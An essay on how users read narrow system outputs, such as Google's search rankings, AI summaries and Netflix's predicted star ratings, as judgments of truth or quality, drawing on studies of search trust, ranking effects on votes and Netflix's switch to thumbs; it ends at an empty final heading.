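# When Users Treat a Narrow System's Outputs as Verdicts on Broader Questions

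## What a system computes and what users take it to mean

Netflix used to show stars beside its films. They predicted only how much the individual viewer would enjoy a film, but a viewer could easily take them as a measure of its quality. People can make the same mistake with other recommenders (systems that select or order items for a user, usually by predicting what the user will choose or like), search engines and chatbots. Each computes something limited, such as a page's likely relevance to a query or a plausible reply to a message, but people often read the result as a judgment of truth, merit, importance or right and wrong.

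Scope misattribution means treating a system's output as the answer to a broader question than the one the system answers. The term is not established among researchers, who have published the findings it covers under other names in psychology, communication research and studies of how people use computers.

Each case has a computed question, an output, and a broader question. The computed question is the one the output actually answers, and the system's data, training target and ranking rule determine it. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008), a chapter on how young people judge the credibility of digital media, briefly mentions an example, the New York Times website's list of the day's most e-mailed stories. Producing this list takes only counting and sorting, with no training, so the computed question is roughly "which stories did readers of this site e-mail most often today?" The output is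 a ranked list of headlines. The broader question is whatever a reader takes the list to settle, perhaps which of the day's stories matter most or which are the best reported. People forward stories because they are funny, infuriating, or useful to someone they know, so an exact count can leave both of those questions unanswered.

It is harder to identify which question a trained system's output answers. A model trained to predict clicks predicts only clicks, even if its designers hoped to measure satisfaction. Developers train chatbots toward several targets at once, so no single sentence captures the question a reply answers. A chatbot's reply is also worded as a direct answer. Someone who asks whether a novel is good gets a sentence about whether it is good, and nothing in the wording shows that the output is narrower than the question.

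The closest measurements come from research on explanations of AI predictions. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tested 316 people on charts about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One kind of chart showed how much each fact about an applicant had raised or lowered the score. The other was a curve showing how the score would change if one fact changed. Participants could answer four of the ten questions from the chart; for the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". Among people who had only the chart, those with the first kind got 67.6% of the answerable questions right but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones as such. Those with the curve recognised 16.4%.

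Interviews with nine people suggested how this happens. When a chart lacked what they wanted, they often made a plausible assumption about how it worked and reasoned from that, for instance by treating the shape of a curve as evidence of how important a fact was. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", but note that a limited scope alone does not make an explanation leaky, since the same chart can serve one question well and mislead on another. Scope misattribution is likewise a relation between an output and a question, so nobody can find it by inspecting the output alone.

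*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with 200 people, in which the explanations people understood best were also the ones they most often over-interpreted. Those who misread the explanations were more confident than those who saw their limits. The explanations were charts about a model, and it is an open question whether the pattern carries over to star ratings. If it does, making a display simpler could make the wider reading more common.

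Scope misattribution is related to an older concern in psychological testing, construct validity, which *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) explains as the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. An AI system that scores 80% on a test is probably better than one that scores 50%, but the items may all have been trivially easy, so the scores don't show how capable either system is. In that case the problem is what the testers claim the test measures, whereas scope misattribution can arise even when a system's makers claim only that it answers a narrow question and users take its output to answer a broader one.

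### Difference from over-reliance

Scope misattribution is distinct from over-reliance, which already has a large literature. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines over-reliance in the typical way, as accepting incorrect output from an AI system or delegating decisions to it when that is inappropriate. Its example is a doctor who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. The doctor wanted to know what illness the patient had, and the system answered that question incorrectly. Over-reliance in this strict sense means accepting a wrong answer to the question the system computed.

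Taking a correct popularity count as proof of merit is a different mistake from over-reliance, in which users accept a system's errors. An auditor would find nothing to fix in the count. Improving a system's accuracy reduces over-reliance by leaving users fewer errors to accept, but it does not make popularity a measure of merit. Greater accuracy might even make this mistake more common, if people who have watched a system succeed at its narrow task extend their trust to wider ones.

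The boundary is less clear in the second half of the definition. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also includes inappropriate delegation, and a person who lets a relevance ranking decide which of two claims is true has delegated in that sense. Both mistakes can also occur together, as when someone buys clicks to inflate a count and a reader takes the inflated count as a measure of merit. Chatbots complicate the distinction further because, according to the same paper, their outputs can be partly correct or subjective. Where people disagree about the right answer, a researcher cannot score acceptance of an output as an error, but can still find out whether the user treated a plausible reply as final.

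### Two proposed psychological causes

The psychologists Kahneman and Frederick (2002) proposed in *Representativeness Revisited* that people often deal with a hard question by answering an easier one. They called this attribute substitution. A person sets out to assess one attribute of an object (the target attribute) but instead assesses another that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute).

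Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, describes a survey that asked students how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. The dating question had apparently called up students' feelings about their love lives, which they then used to answer the happiness question, though Kahneman acknowledges that this is an inference from the correlation.

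He regards an experiment that he and Amos Tversky published in 1973 as more direct. It had three groups:

- One group estimated what share of graduate students belonged to each of nine fields.
- Another read a sketch of a fictitious student, Tom W., and ranked the fields by how closely he resembled a typical student in each.
- The last group, all graduate students in psychology, read the same sketch and ranked the fields by how likely he was to be in each.

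The researchers told the psychology students that the sketch was based on personality tests of doubtful validity, so it made sense to rely on the sizes of the fields. But the students' rankings correlated almost perfectly with the resemblance rankings (0.98) and negatively with the estimated sizes (−0.63).

A displayed rank seems to be a ready-made heuristic attribute. Judging a novel's merit takes hours of reading and may never produce a firm answer, while its place on a list is visible at once. Applying Kahneman's idea to rankings is a hypothesis, because the substitutes in his examples come from people's own impressions and not from a number on a screen. Kahneman thinks the students in the dating survey didn't notice the switch. If users of a ranking don't notice it either, people whose choices closely follow the rank could sincerely answer "no" when a survey asks whether they equate rank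 with merit.

The switch is not inevitable, either. In an auction study that Kahneman cites, inexperienced bidders who each saw only one set of sports cards offered an average of $4.05 for a small set in good condition and $1.82 for a larger set that added some poor cards. Bidders who saw both sets offered an average of $2.89 for the smaller one and $3.32 for the larger. Showing options side by side can evidently make a considerable difference to how people judge them.

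In Sundar's explanation, a feature of a device or website cues the user to apply a rule of thumb for judging credibility. One such rule is the machine heuristic, the assumption that a selection made by a machine must be objective and free of ideological bias. Sundar uses it to explain the results of an experiment conducted with Clifford Nass, in which people read identical online news stories and were told that news editors, other users, the computer or they themselves had chosen them. Readers rated the stories higher in quality when told that the computer, rather than editors, had chosen them.

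Stories that "other users" had supposedly picked did best. Sundar attributes this to a bandwagon heuristic (if others think a story is good, so should I). He rightly qualifies both explanations with "probably", since he proposed them to explain existing ratings. A computed list of popular items supplies both cues, because a machine sorts items that a crowd has chosen.

Later work has made the machine heuristic easier to measure and its effect less certain. *Machine heuristic* (2024) used three surveys with a total of 1,129 respondents to build a seven-item scale of how strongly a person holds it. People differ in direction as well as strength. In a study of content moderation, *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) found that people who distrust other humans tend to be more positive toward machines.

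Attribute substitution and the machine heuristic also lead to different predictions. Substitution should work just as well with a bestseller list handwritten by a shop assistant, whereas the machine heuristic applies only when the reader sees a machine as the source. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, came close to testing this difference. They showed 233 people a tweet from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the machine heuristic rated the tweet as more objective and more accurate, but the human or AI label made no significant difference across the whole sample. A post hoc analysis found that the label mattered only among people who strongly endorsed the heuristic. A study of one tweet and 233 people cannot rule out a small effect, but it gives some reason to doubt that a machine label alone now has much effect on the average reader.

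### When the wider inference is reasonable

People are often sensible to use a narrow system's outputs as evidence about broader questions, which is a serious objection to calling the practice a mistake. Search engine designers do the same. Lewandowski (2012), in *Credibility in Web Search Engines*, explains that search engines do not measure credibility explicitly; they largely rely on popularity instead, in the form of links, clicks and reading time, often with good results. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) describes a user who cannot assess a video's quality before watching it and so treats popularity as a noisy indication of it. People who value popularity for its own sake, perhaps because they want to talk about the film that everyone else has seen, are not misreading anything.

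An example with invented figures shows how much a place on a top list can raise the chance that a work has high merit. Suppose 20% of the works in a field have high merit, and the list includes 30% of those and 15% of the rest. Out of 1,000 works, 200 have high merit, and 60 of them make the list. Of the other 800, 120 make it. The list therefore holds 180 works, and a listed work has a one-in-three chance of high merit, compared with one in five for all works in the field.

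A reader with nothing else to go on does better choosing from the list, where a third of the works have high merit, compared with 20% overall. But a reader who assumes that every listed work has high merit will be wrong about the other two-thirds, and one who ignores unlisted works will miss 140 of the 200 works with high merit. Absence from the list is only weak evidence against a work, since about 17% of unlisted works (140 of 820) have high merit.

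The same calculation in odds form is

odds of high merit after listing = odds before × (share of high-merit works listed ÷ share of other works listed).

Here that gives odds of 1/4 × (0.30 ÷ 0.15) = 1/2, or a probability of one in three. The ratio in brackets is 2, and it would have to be 36 for a place on the list to make high merit 90% likely. The starting odds matter just as much. If only 5% of works had high merit, a place on the same list would raise the chance to a little under one in ten. The psychology students in the Tom W. experiment neglected the equivalent starting figure, the sizes of the fields.

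A user can rarely see the ratio, and it can shrink without changing how the list looks. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (2017) describes how popularity can reinforce early chance differences until they become a settled ranking that need not reflect quality. In the invented field, a list of 180 works chosen without regard to merit would include 18% of each group, so the ratio would be 1 and a listed work's chance of high merit would stay at one in five.

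Lewandowski also points out that popularity measures depend on people judging credibility for themselves, yet most users click only on the first results. To the extent that users rely on the ranking to judge credibility, their clicks add no new evidence of it.

When a study finds that popularity is a good proxy for quality, the result depends on how the study defines quality. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (2022) cites a finding that popularity on the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News reflects quality fairly strongly. Quality there meant the number of votes an article would have received if the same number of users had seen each article under unbiased conditions. The finding therefore relates actual popularity to popularity under fairer conditions, and does not establish whether either tracks merit.

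So the objection is correct that a wider inference is not always an error. A person errs when they give the output too much weight, treating a one-in-three chance as settled.

### Tests for each case

Four questions separate a well-documented case from a merely plausible one.

- What did the system compute? The answer lies in its data, its training target and its ranking rule, so far as the company has disclosed them. Where it has not, outsiders have to reconstruct the computed question, and they may get it wrong.
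- What did people infer? "True", "good", "important" and "morally right" are different conclusions, and an output can be fair evidence for one of them and worthless for another.
- Did anyone measure the inference, or did critics only presume it? Clicks do not settle this. People tend to choose items placed higher in a list whatever their content (the position effect), so a click on the top item need not express any belief about its merit. An experiment that changes the output, keeps the content the same and then asks for a judgment on the broader question is much better evidence. So is a document in which users explain what they took the output to establish.
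- Who acted on it? A viewer who picks a dull film loses an evening. When an institution acts on the same kind of reading, the cost can fall on people who never saw the output. And where users' actions become data for later outputs, in a feedback loop, one group's misreading can change what the next group sees.

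## Google's ranking, taken as a sign of truth

Google orders pages largely by how well they match a query and by how much attention other people have given them. Its founders measured attention through links. Brin and Page (1998), in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, described a method called PageRank, in which every page passes a share of its own score to the pages it links to. In its usual form:

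score of a page = (1 − d)/N + d × (the sum, over all pages linking to it, of each one's score ÷ its number of outgoing links)

N is the number of pages on the web and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A page scores well when high-scoring pages link to it and to few others. The formula has no term for why someone made a link, so a link from an article debunking a hoax raises the hoax's score just as a believer's link would.

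Google now combines links with many other signals and does not publish the full method. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, point out that search engines also learn from clicks. Because of the position effect, this can create a feedback loop. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2017), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, first published in 2005, had already compared clicks with eye movements and with people's considered judgments of relevance, and concluded that clicks are "informative but biased".

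Google says that it also tries to favour trustworthy sources, but one of its signs of trustworthiness is whether other prominent sites link to a page. Its ranking is therefore roughly an estimate of which pages a person who typed those words will probably find useful. For most queries a useful page is also an accurate one, but it can be inaccurate when a false claim is popular, or when hardly anyone except the claim's believers has written about it.

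### Clicks on reordered results

The best-known evidence that people trust Google's order comes from *In Google we trust*, an eye-tracking experiment by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007). According to the Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007), 22 Cornell undergraduates each used Google to answer ten questions. One group saw Google's ten results in their real order, another saw the first two swapped, and a third saw the whole list reversed.

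The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the short descriptions under them were less relevant to the task. Those who got the altered pages examined them more closely but still succeeded less often. Pan and colleagues concluded that students had substantial trust in Google's ability to rank results by relevance.

Google was trying to rank pages by relevance, so this is trust in the ranking as a measure of relevance. A student who picked a poorly matching link because it came first over-relied on that measure. The finding doesn't show whether the student also thought the first-ranked page was more truthful than the fifth.

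Schultheiß and colleagues repeated the experiment in April 2016 with 25 students at a large German university. They used the same three arrangements and ten new tasks, such as finding a zoo's homepage or the year a clinic opened. After each task, participants rated the relevance of every description and every page from 0 to 100.

| Arrangement | Position of Google's top result | Its share of first clicks | Average time spent on the results page |
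|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1st | about 80% | 16.5 seconds |
| First two swapped | 2nd | about 55% | 23.4 seconds |
| Reversed | 10th | about 50% | 37.6 seconds |

Google's top result still drew about half of all first clicks when it appeared at the bottom of the page. It would have lost almost all its clicks there if position alone had guided the students, so most of its appeal came from its content. Position still mattered, because the last five results drew no first clicks in the normal order, but some drew up to 10% when they filled the top five places.

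A statistical model of the clicks gave a similar result. The F value was 33.7 for relevance and 8.3 for position (a larger F value means that a factor accounts for more of the variation, relative to what remains unexplained). For eye movements, position had the larger value, at 7.5 compared with 3.6 for relevance. Where the students looked depended more on the ranking, but they mostly clicked on results that suited the task.

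Comparing the two studies cannot establish that trust in Google has declined, although the German study's title suggests it has. Most of the German participants were studying library and information science or a related subject, and Schultheiß and colleagues suspect that courses on web searching affected their choices. Pan and colleagues also used five outside judges to rate relevance, while the German participants rated the results themselves. Schultheiß and colleagues consider self-rating an improvement, and in one way it is, since relevance depends on what the searcher wants. But participants may rate a result highly because they have just clicked on it, which would exaggerate the effect of relevance on clicks. With about eight people in each group, small differences are also hard to detect.

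### Beliefs about listed sites

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, asks people who have used a search engine in the past year whether they think the sites it lists are accurate and unbiased, which clicks alone cannot reveal. In Ofcom's *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025), 27% said that listed sites will have accurate and unbiased information, up from 23% a year earlier and 20% in 2018. Another 62% thought that some of the sites would be accurate or unbiased and some would not.

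Ofcom's *Adult Online Knowledge and Understanding Survey 2024* reports detailed results from 2,968 search users in autumn 2024. Among people aged 25 to 34, 36% thought the sites listed in search results would be accurate and unbiased, compared with 18% of those aged 55 and over. The belief was also more common in the highest occupational group, which includes senior managers and professionals (31%), than in the next group down, which includes clerical workers and junior managers (20%). It is evidently not confined to people with low-status jobs or little experience of the internet.

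This is the most direct evidence of scope misattribution in search, because respondents themselves drew the wider conclusion. However, Ofcom asked only about a site being listed, and somebody who thinks every listed site is accurate has no reason to trust the first result more than the tenth. Respondents also chose from four ready-made answers, so some may have picked this one to express a general feeling that Google finds decent sites, and would still reject an obviously false page.

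For its other search question, Ofcom showed the same people a Google results page for "walking boots" with the first four links labelled "sponsored", and asked which explanations applied to those links. Only 51% gave the correct explanation, that companies had paid for the position, and no other.

Some of the other half also spotted the adverts. Respondents could choose several explanations, and 66% said that companies had paid, including 15% who also chose something else. Another 8% did not know. About a quarter gave only other explanations, usually that the links were the most popular or the most relevant. These people misidentified the computed question by taking a paid position for an earned one. The test did not measure whether they also thought the adverts were truthful. Among search users, 40% said they were confident about recognising advertising online and then failed the test.

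Ofcom put its 2024 search questions to an online panel, but for the 2026 report it surveyed 7,533 adults through a mixture of online panels and face-to-face interviews. Because of this change, Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), which announced the results, describes this year's trends as only "indicative". It gives no new figure for how many people believe that listed sites are accurate and unbiased.

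*Media audiences are engaged, but selective and skeptical* (Price, 2026) gives a pass rate of 52% for the advert test, but also gives 52% as the figure for people aged 16 to 24 alone. If the 52% figure applies to everyone, performance has hardly changed.

### Clicking without trusting

*Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024) reports three experiments that measured clicks and trust separately. The researchers recruited 3,196 people in the United States during 2022 and showed them imitation search results pages, most in Google's style, for questions about Covid-19. Each page had ten results. The researchers shuffled the accurate ones for every participant, so a high position did not indicate quality. On some pages, they replaced one of the top three results with a false one.

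Participants clicked the result they would use to answer the question. The page then reappeared with one result highlighted in its original place, and they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that it was trustworthy. In the second and third experiments, the rating question was about the source and defined a trustworthy one as "authoritative, credible, unbiased, and reliable".

Each step down the page reduced the odds of a click by 16%, so the tenth result had about a fifth of the first one's odds (0.84⁹ ≈ 0.21). But trust did not vary with rank, either for results people had clicked or for those they had passed over. Relevance ratings did not vary with rank either, which counts against Pan and colleagues' explanation of why people click higher results. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also call the title *In Google we trust* misleading, because the trust it refers to is trust in relevance.

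The trust ratings varied with other factors. People rated accurate results 0.69 points higher if they had clicked them, and rated false results 1.56 points lower than accurate ones. Only 2.6% of people who saw a false result clicked on it, and its presence did not reduce trust in the accurate results below it.

A simple model shows how clicks can depend on rank when trust does not. Suppose a reader starts at the top and clicks the first result that looks good enough, and that every result has a 20% chance of looking good enough. The chance of a click at position k is

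0.2 × 0.8^(k − 1)

which gives 20% for the first result, 8% for the fifth and less than 3% for the tenth. This imaginary reader has no opinion at all about what rank means. Someone who believed that Google lists the most truthful page first could produce the same clicks, and a log of clicks would not distinguish between them. So choosing by rank does not show belief in rank. Williams-Ceci and colleagues favour an explanation of the effort-saving kind, such as the convenience of finding information quickly.

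Glick, Seabright and their co-authors analyzed click-through rates and reached a different conclusion, that rank affects clicks partly by directing people's limited attention but mainly by lending a site the search engine's reputation. This is a serious alternative, but they inferred it from clicks, whereas Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked people what they thought. Even if Glick and Seabright are right, users could be relying on Google's reputation for finding relevant pages rather than for checking facts.

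Asking people to rate a source has a weakness too, because it makes them stop and assess the source, which they might not do when searching for themselves. Someone in a hurry could absorb a claim from the top result without forming a view of its source. The participants were also younger, more liberal and more supportive of vaccination than Americans in general. The false results were blatant, and rank could matter more when a false page looks respectable. The researchers tried to make judging harder by using unfamiliar sources in the second experiment and questions on which medical opinion was divided in the third, but rank still had no effect on trust.

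These findings are compatible with Ofcom's survey. Every search result in the experiments was on the list, so the researchers could not test whether being listed makes a site seem accurate. The low ratings for false results suggest that users abandon any such belief when a page is plainly wrong.

The third experiment also tested two warning banners on 1,200 people. Google's existing banner, which warned that the results were changing quickly, had no measurable effect on trust. The researchers' own banner, which warned that the reputations of the sources were unknown, reduced trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47 on the five-point scale. Too few people rated the false results for the researchers to tell whether this banner reduced trust in those as well. Its warning applied to the whole page, so it didn't help readers decide which results to doubt.

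### How a ranking can still change beliefs

A ranking can influence what people believe even if they never treat position as a sign of truth, because it affects what they read. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections*, report five election experiments with 4,556 people in all. In the first four, Americans used an imitation search engine to read about the 2010 Australian election, in which Julia Gillard faced Tony Abbott. Everyone had access to the same 30 web pages. One group saw the pages favouring Gillard first, another saw those favouring Abbott first, and a control group saw a mixture.

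Participants said whom they would vote for before and after searching. In the largest American experiment, which had 2,100 participants, the number who would vote for the favoured candidate grew by 37.1%. That is a percentage of the candidate's original supporters, not of all voters. If 200 people started out evenly divided, the favoured candidate would go from 100 votes to about 137, or from 50% to 69%.

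Americans with no stake in an Australian election should be unusually easy to sway. The fifth experiment recruited 2,150 undecided voters in India during the country's 2014 election. They were choosing among real candidates and had been through months of campaigning. The growth among them was 10.6%, which would still be enough to matter in a close race if a search engine's real results were ever that one-sided and the effect lasted until polling day.

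The same researchers and two colleagues replicated the effect in experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries (Epstein, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson, 2017, *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*). They also tested alerts that flag biased rankings. Without an alert, support grew by 39.0%, almost the same as in the earlier experiments. The effect disappeared only when pages for the two candidates alternated down the list.

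Draws and colleagues (2021) got a different result in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They recruited people with mild opinions on debated topics and gave them search results that were balanced overall. They varied only how biased the order was, and this made no difference to how much people's attitudes changed. In exploratory analyses, people tended to move towards whichever view was more common among the results they had examined.

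That could also explain the election experiments. Someone who opens the first five links in a biased ranking reads five pages favouring one candidate, and would probably be swayed by the same pages if a friend had sent them. On this account, the order determines which evidence people see, but they don't treat the order itself as evidence. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs a dedicated test, but it suggests a subtler kind of scope misattribution, in which readers assume the first few results are a fair sample of the available information.

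A similar problem arises when people use a search engine to check a news story, as media literacy courses often advise. Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this advice in five experiments. Participants judged recent news articles, some of which professional fact-checkers had found to be false or misleading. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search online made them 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. The increase is relative, so if 30 in 100 people would have believed an article without searching, about 36 would after searching.

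Aslett and colleagues recorded the search results some participants saw, and found the effect concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sites. These results were partly due to the wording of the query. Of the queries that used a false article's own headline or web address, 77% returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. A new false story can fall into what researchers call a data void, a subject on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing. The pages that best match its headline are then often copies of the story or come from sites that repeat its claim.

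Someone who pastes a headline into a search engine wants to know whether the story is true, but the search engine returns pages that resemble the headline. Three sites making the same claim can look like independent confirmation even if all three copied it from one place. The experiments show that a sincere attempt to check a story can make people more likely to believe it when the results are poor. They do not show that rank persuaded anyone, because the researchers did not vary the order of the results.

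### AI summaries above the links

Google now often places an AI-written summary, which it calls an AI Overview, above its links. The software has already selected pages and combined them into an answer, so the reader mainly decides whether to look further, instead of choosing a page from a list and then deciding whether to believe it. ICT Business' *UK Users Are Turning to AI Search* reports an Ofcom finding that about 30% of keyword searches now produce an AI-supported response. According to Price, 75% of UK adults encounter AI summaries when they search.

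Many readers stop at Google's AI summary. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1%. When it had no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

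This study was observational. Google is more likely to produce summaries for some queries than others, and people who ask a simple factual question may need fewer clicks anyway. The absence of a click also doesn't show that a reader believed the summary, because some readers will have accepted it while others may have found it useless and given up.

Ofcom interviews about 20 people every year for a long-running study. In the 2025 report, most of those who discussed Google's summaries found them helpful, but they differed over how far to trust them. Jenny, aged 31, said she read the summaries and found them useful for basic questions, but did not rely on them.

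According to Reuters Institute figures reported in Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*, a fifth of people worldwide trust answers from AI chatbots, but only 6% in the UK do. People who distrust chatbots may still trust a fluent paragraph at the top of a familiar Google page because of the search engine's reputation.

The best comparison of a written answer with a list of search results comes from randomized experiments. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) asked people to research and compare products using either a traditional search engine or a tool that answered through a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Those with the AI tool finished faster and made fewer queries. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the tool's information was reliable, but many of them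 accepted its answer when it was wrong.

This was over-reliance. The tasks concerned facts about products, where an answer is either right or wrong, and the tool was a separate assistant with no list of links beneath it. There is less evidence about over-reliance when claims are disputed. Readers who look at more than one result in a list can at least see that sources disagree, but those who read a summary may accept its answer without learning of the disagreement.

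## Netflix's star ratings, taken as a measure of quality

Netflix said that its customers had misread its star ratings, and gave this as a reason for scrapping them in 2017. The stars beside a title that a subscriber had not yet rated showed Netflix's prediction of how many stars that subscriber would give it, but many people thought they showed the average of everyone's ratings.

### How Netflix predicted a rating

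*The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) explains that Netflix long treated recommending a video as the same problem as predicting its rating. When it rented DVDs by post, a rating was its main evidence that a customer had watched the disc. Netflix ran a public competition, the Netflix Prize, to improve the predictions, and in 2015 it was still using algorithms from the competition.

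Those algorithms were elaborate, but a standard simplified version adds four numbers:

predicted rating = mean of all ratings + viewer's tendency + title's tendency + taste match

The viewer's tendency is how generously this person rates compared with other people. The title's tendency is how far above or below the mean people usually rate this title. The taste match is whatever remains, because this person likes or dislikes this kind of thing more than most people do. With invented figures, two people could see very different predictions for the same film:

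| | First viewer | Second viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ratings | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Viewer's tendency | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Title's tendency | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Taste match | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| Predicted rating | 2.9 | 4.8 |

To calculate the taste match, the model scores each film on a set of traits and each viewer on how much they like each trait. It then multiplies the two scores for each trait and adds up the results. Suppose the film scores 0.8 for slowness and 0.5 for dark humour, and the first viewer scores −1.0 and −0.2. The match is (0.8 × −1.0) + (0.5 × −0.2) = −0.9. In a real system the traits have no names. The model starts with arbitrary scores and adjusts them until its predictions come close to the ratings people have already given.

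The film's average rating would be about 4.1 (the mean plus the title's tendency) if the people who rated it were typical in generosity and taste. The first viewer, seeing 2.9 stars, might conclude that the public thought the film mediocre, when the public liked it. The stars did not show general opinion, but they were weak evidence of it because the prediction was based partly on the film's average rating.

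### What subscribers took the stars to mean

Liedtke (2017), in *Netflix is looking for a thumbs-up as star ratings fade away*, reported Netflix's finding that too many subscribers mistook its predicted stars for the average of all users' ratings. In its announcement, *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, Netflix attributed the confusion to shopping and review sites, where subscribers had learned, correctly, to read the stars beside a restaurant or a pair of shoes as an average.

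Netflix did not publish the share of subscribers who made this mistake or explain how it had found out. Customer confusion was also a convenient justification for an unpopular change. But readers' comments under a March 2017 report in Variety show that some people did misread the stars. One reader thought that stars gave "a clearer picture of what the public thinks" than thumbs would. Another called the stars "global" and saw rating as a way to tell other people about a programme's quality. Others understood the system, including a customer since 2003 who correctly noted that the new percentages would serve the same purpose as the old predicted stars. The comments can't show how common the mistake was, because angry commenters are not a fair sample of subscribers.

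These readers mistook a personal prediction for an average, and they also wanted to use that average as a guide to quality. People use any popular rating this way, and an accurate average would not have stopped these readers from doing so.

### Ratings that answered a different question

The confusion also affected the ratings people gave. Netflix's five-point scale was meant to measure enjoyment, from "hated" to "loved". But according to Quartz's *Netflix doesn't care whether you think the film is good*, some subscribers believed the stars measured quality and rated titles on that basis. Neil Hunt, then Netflix's chief product officer, had described the problem in 2016. In Business Insider's *Netflix will kill its 5-star rating system*, he says that people slip into acting as critics. They enjoy a bad film but give it two stars because they know it is bad, and so tell Netflix that they disliked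 it.

A subscriber might love light comedies but consider them poor films and give them 2.5 stars. If the mean rating is 3.5, and neither the subscriber's ratings nor the comedies' ratings generally run above or below it, the formula can reproduce those 2.5-star ratings only with a taste match of −1.0. The model will then predict 2.5 stars for the next light comedy and rank it below a documentary that the subscriber would admire but rarely choose.

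Checking the predictions against later ratings would not expose the problem, because this subscriber would in fact give the next comedy 2.5 stars. The Netflix Prize rewarded this kind of accuracy. Netflix wanted to predict enjoyment, but its system predicted how many stars a person would click, and some people used stars to judge quality. Those people were partly right to read their predicted stars as a measure of quality, but the stars predicted their own opinion of a film's quality, not the public's.

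Netflix's evidence for the problem was a gap between ratings and viewing, and it concluded that viewing behaviour was the better guide. Todd Yellin, its vice president of product, said in The Verge's *Netflix is ditching five-star ratings in favor of a thumbs-up* that someone might give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to an Adam Sandler comedy, yet watch the comedy ten times more often.

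The gap has other possible explanations. A person may enjoy a harrowing documentary more than a comedy, in that they are glad to have seen it, but want to watch one only a few times a year. One commenter on the Variety report described leaving "fluff" on repeat in the background but watching something good just once, with full attention. That viewer's ratings accurately reflected enjoyment, which a system trained on viewing time would misjudge. Viewing time is also a narrow measure, roughly of what a person will play.

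That question is close to Netflix's commercial interests. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that the company judges its algorithms by how much time members spend watching and how many cancel. They add that by 2015 Netflix no longer relied mainly on predicted stars to choose what to recommend, because streaming showed it what people played, when, and on which device. The misread ratings therefore probably did less harm in the stars' last years than they would have in the DVD era, when Netflix had little else to learn from.

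### Thumbs and percentages

In April 2017 Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, and replaced the predicted stars with a "% Match" score. Netflix said the score came only from the individual's viewing habits and behaviour and was "not a measure of overall popularity across the service". The same comedy might be a 98% match for one person and 65% for another.

Netflix had tested the change from stars to thumbs for over a year. According to The Verge, it gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to hundreds of thousands of new users around the world while other members kept the stars. Users with thumbs gave over 200% more ratings. Popular Science's *Netflix thumb rating system replaces stars* adds that more people took part and each rated more titles.

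Cameron Johnson, Netflix's director of product innovation, took this as a sign that people who see thumbs realise they are teaching the system about their own tastes. He may be right, but choosing between two buttons is also quicker than deciding whether a film deserves three stars or four, and that alone could increase the number of ratings. To tell the two explanations apart, Netflix would have had to ask people in both groups what they thought their ratings were for.

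The increase does show that Netflix collected more data, and probably more information overall. A five-star rating can carry at most about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5) and a thumbs rating at most 1 bit, so three thumbs ratings for every star rating could carry up to 3 bits. The actual amounts are lower when most people give the same answer.

Johnson also told Quartz that thumbs ratings matched what people played more closely than star ratings had. This is better evidence that thumbs reduced the critic problem, since extra clicks alone would not produce a closer match. But Netflix gave no figures, and the comparison assumes that what people play is the right standard.

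None of this tested whether people understood the % Match score. The 200% figure is about the buttons people pressed, not the displayed number they had originally misunderstood. A percentage can also mislead, because review sites such as Rotten Tomatoes use percentages for the share of critics who liked a film. Five years after the change, an explainer in LADbible still told readers that the percentages were personal and not an overall rating. The journalist was guessing that readers needed this explained, but The Independent's *Netflix could drop one of its most obvious features* later relayed a New York Times report that viewers found the score "confounding".

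Missing scores were also ambiguous. Netflix hid scores below a cut-off, which Quartz put at 55%. A title without a percentage might be a poor match, or Netflix might have too little data to score it. One Variety commenter, told that the cut-off was 50%, assumed that a missing score meant a poor match and planned to skip such titles.

### What Netflix shows now

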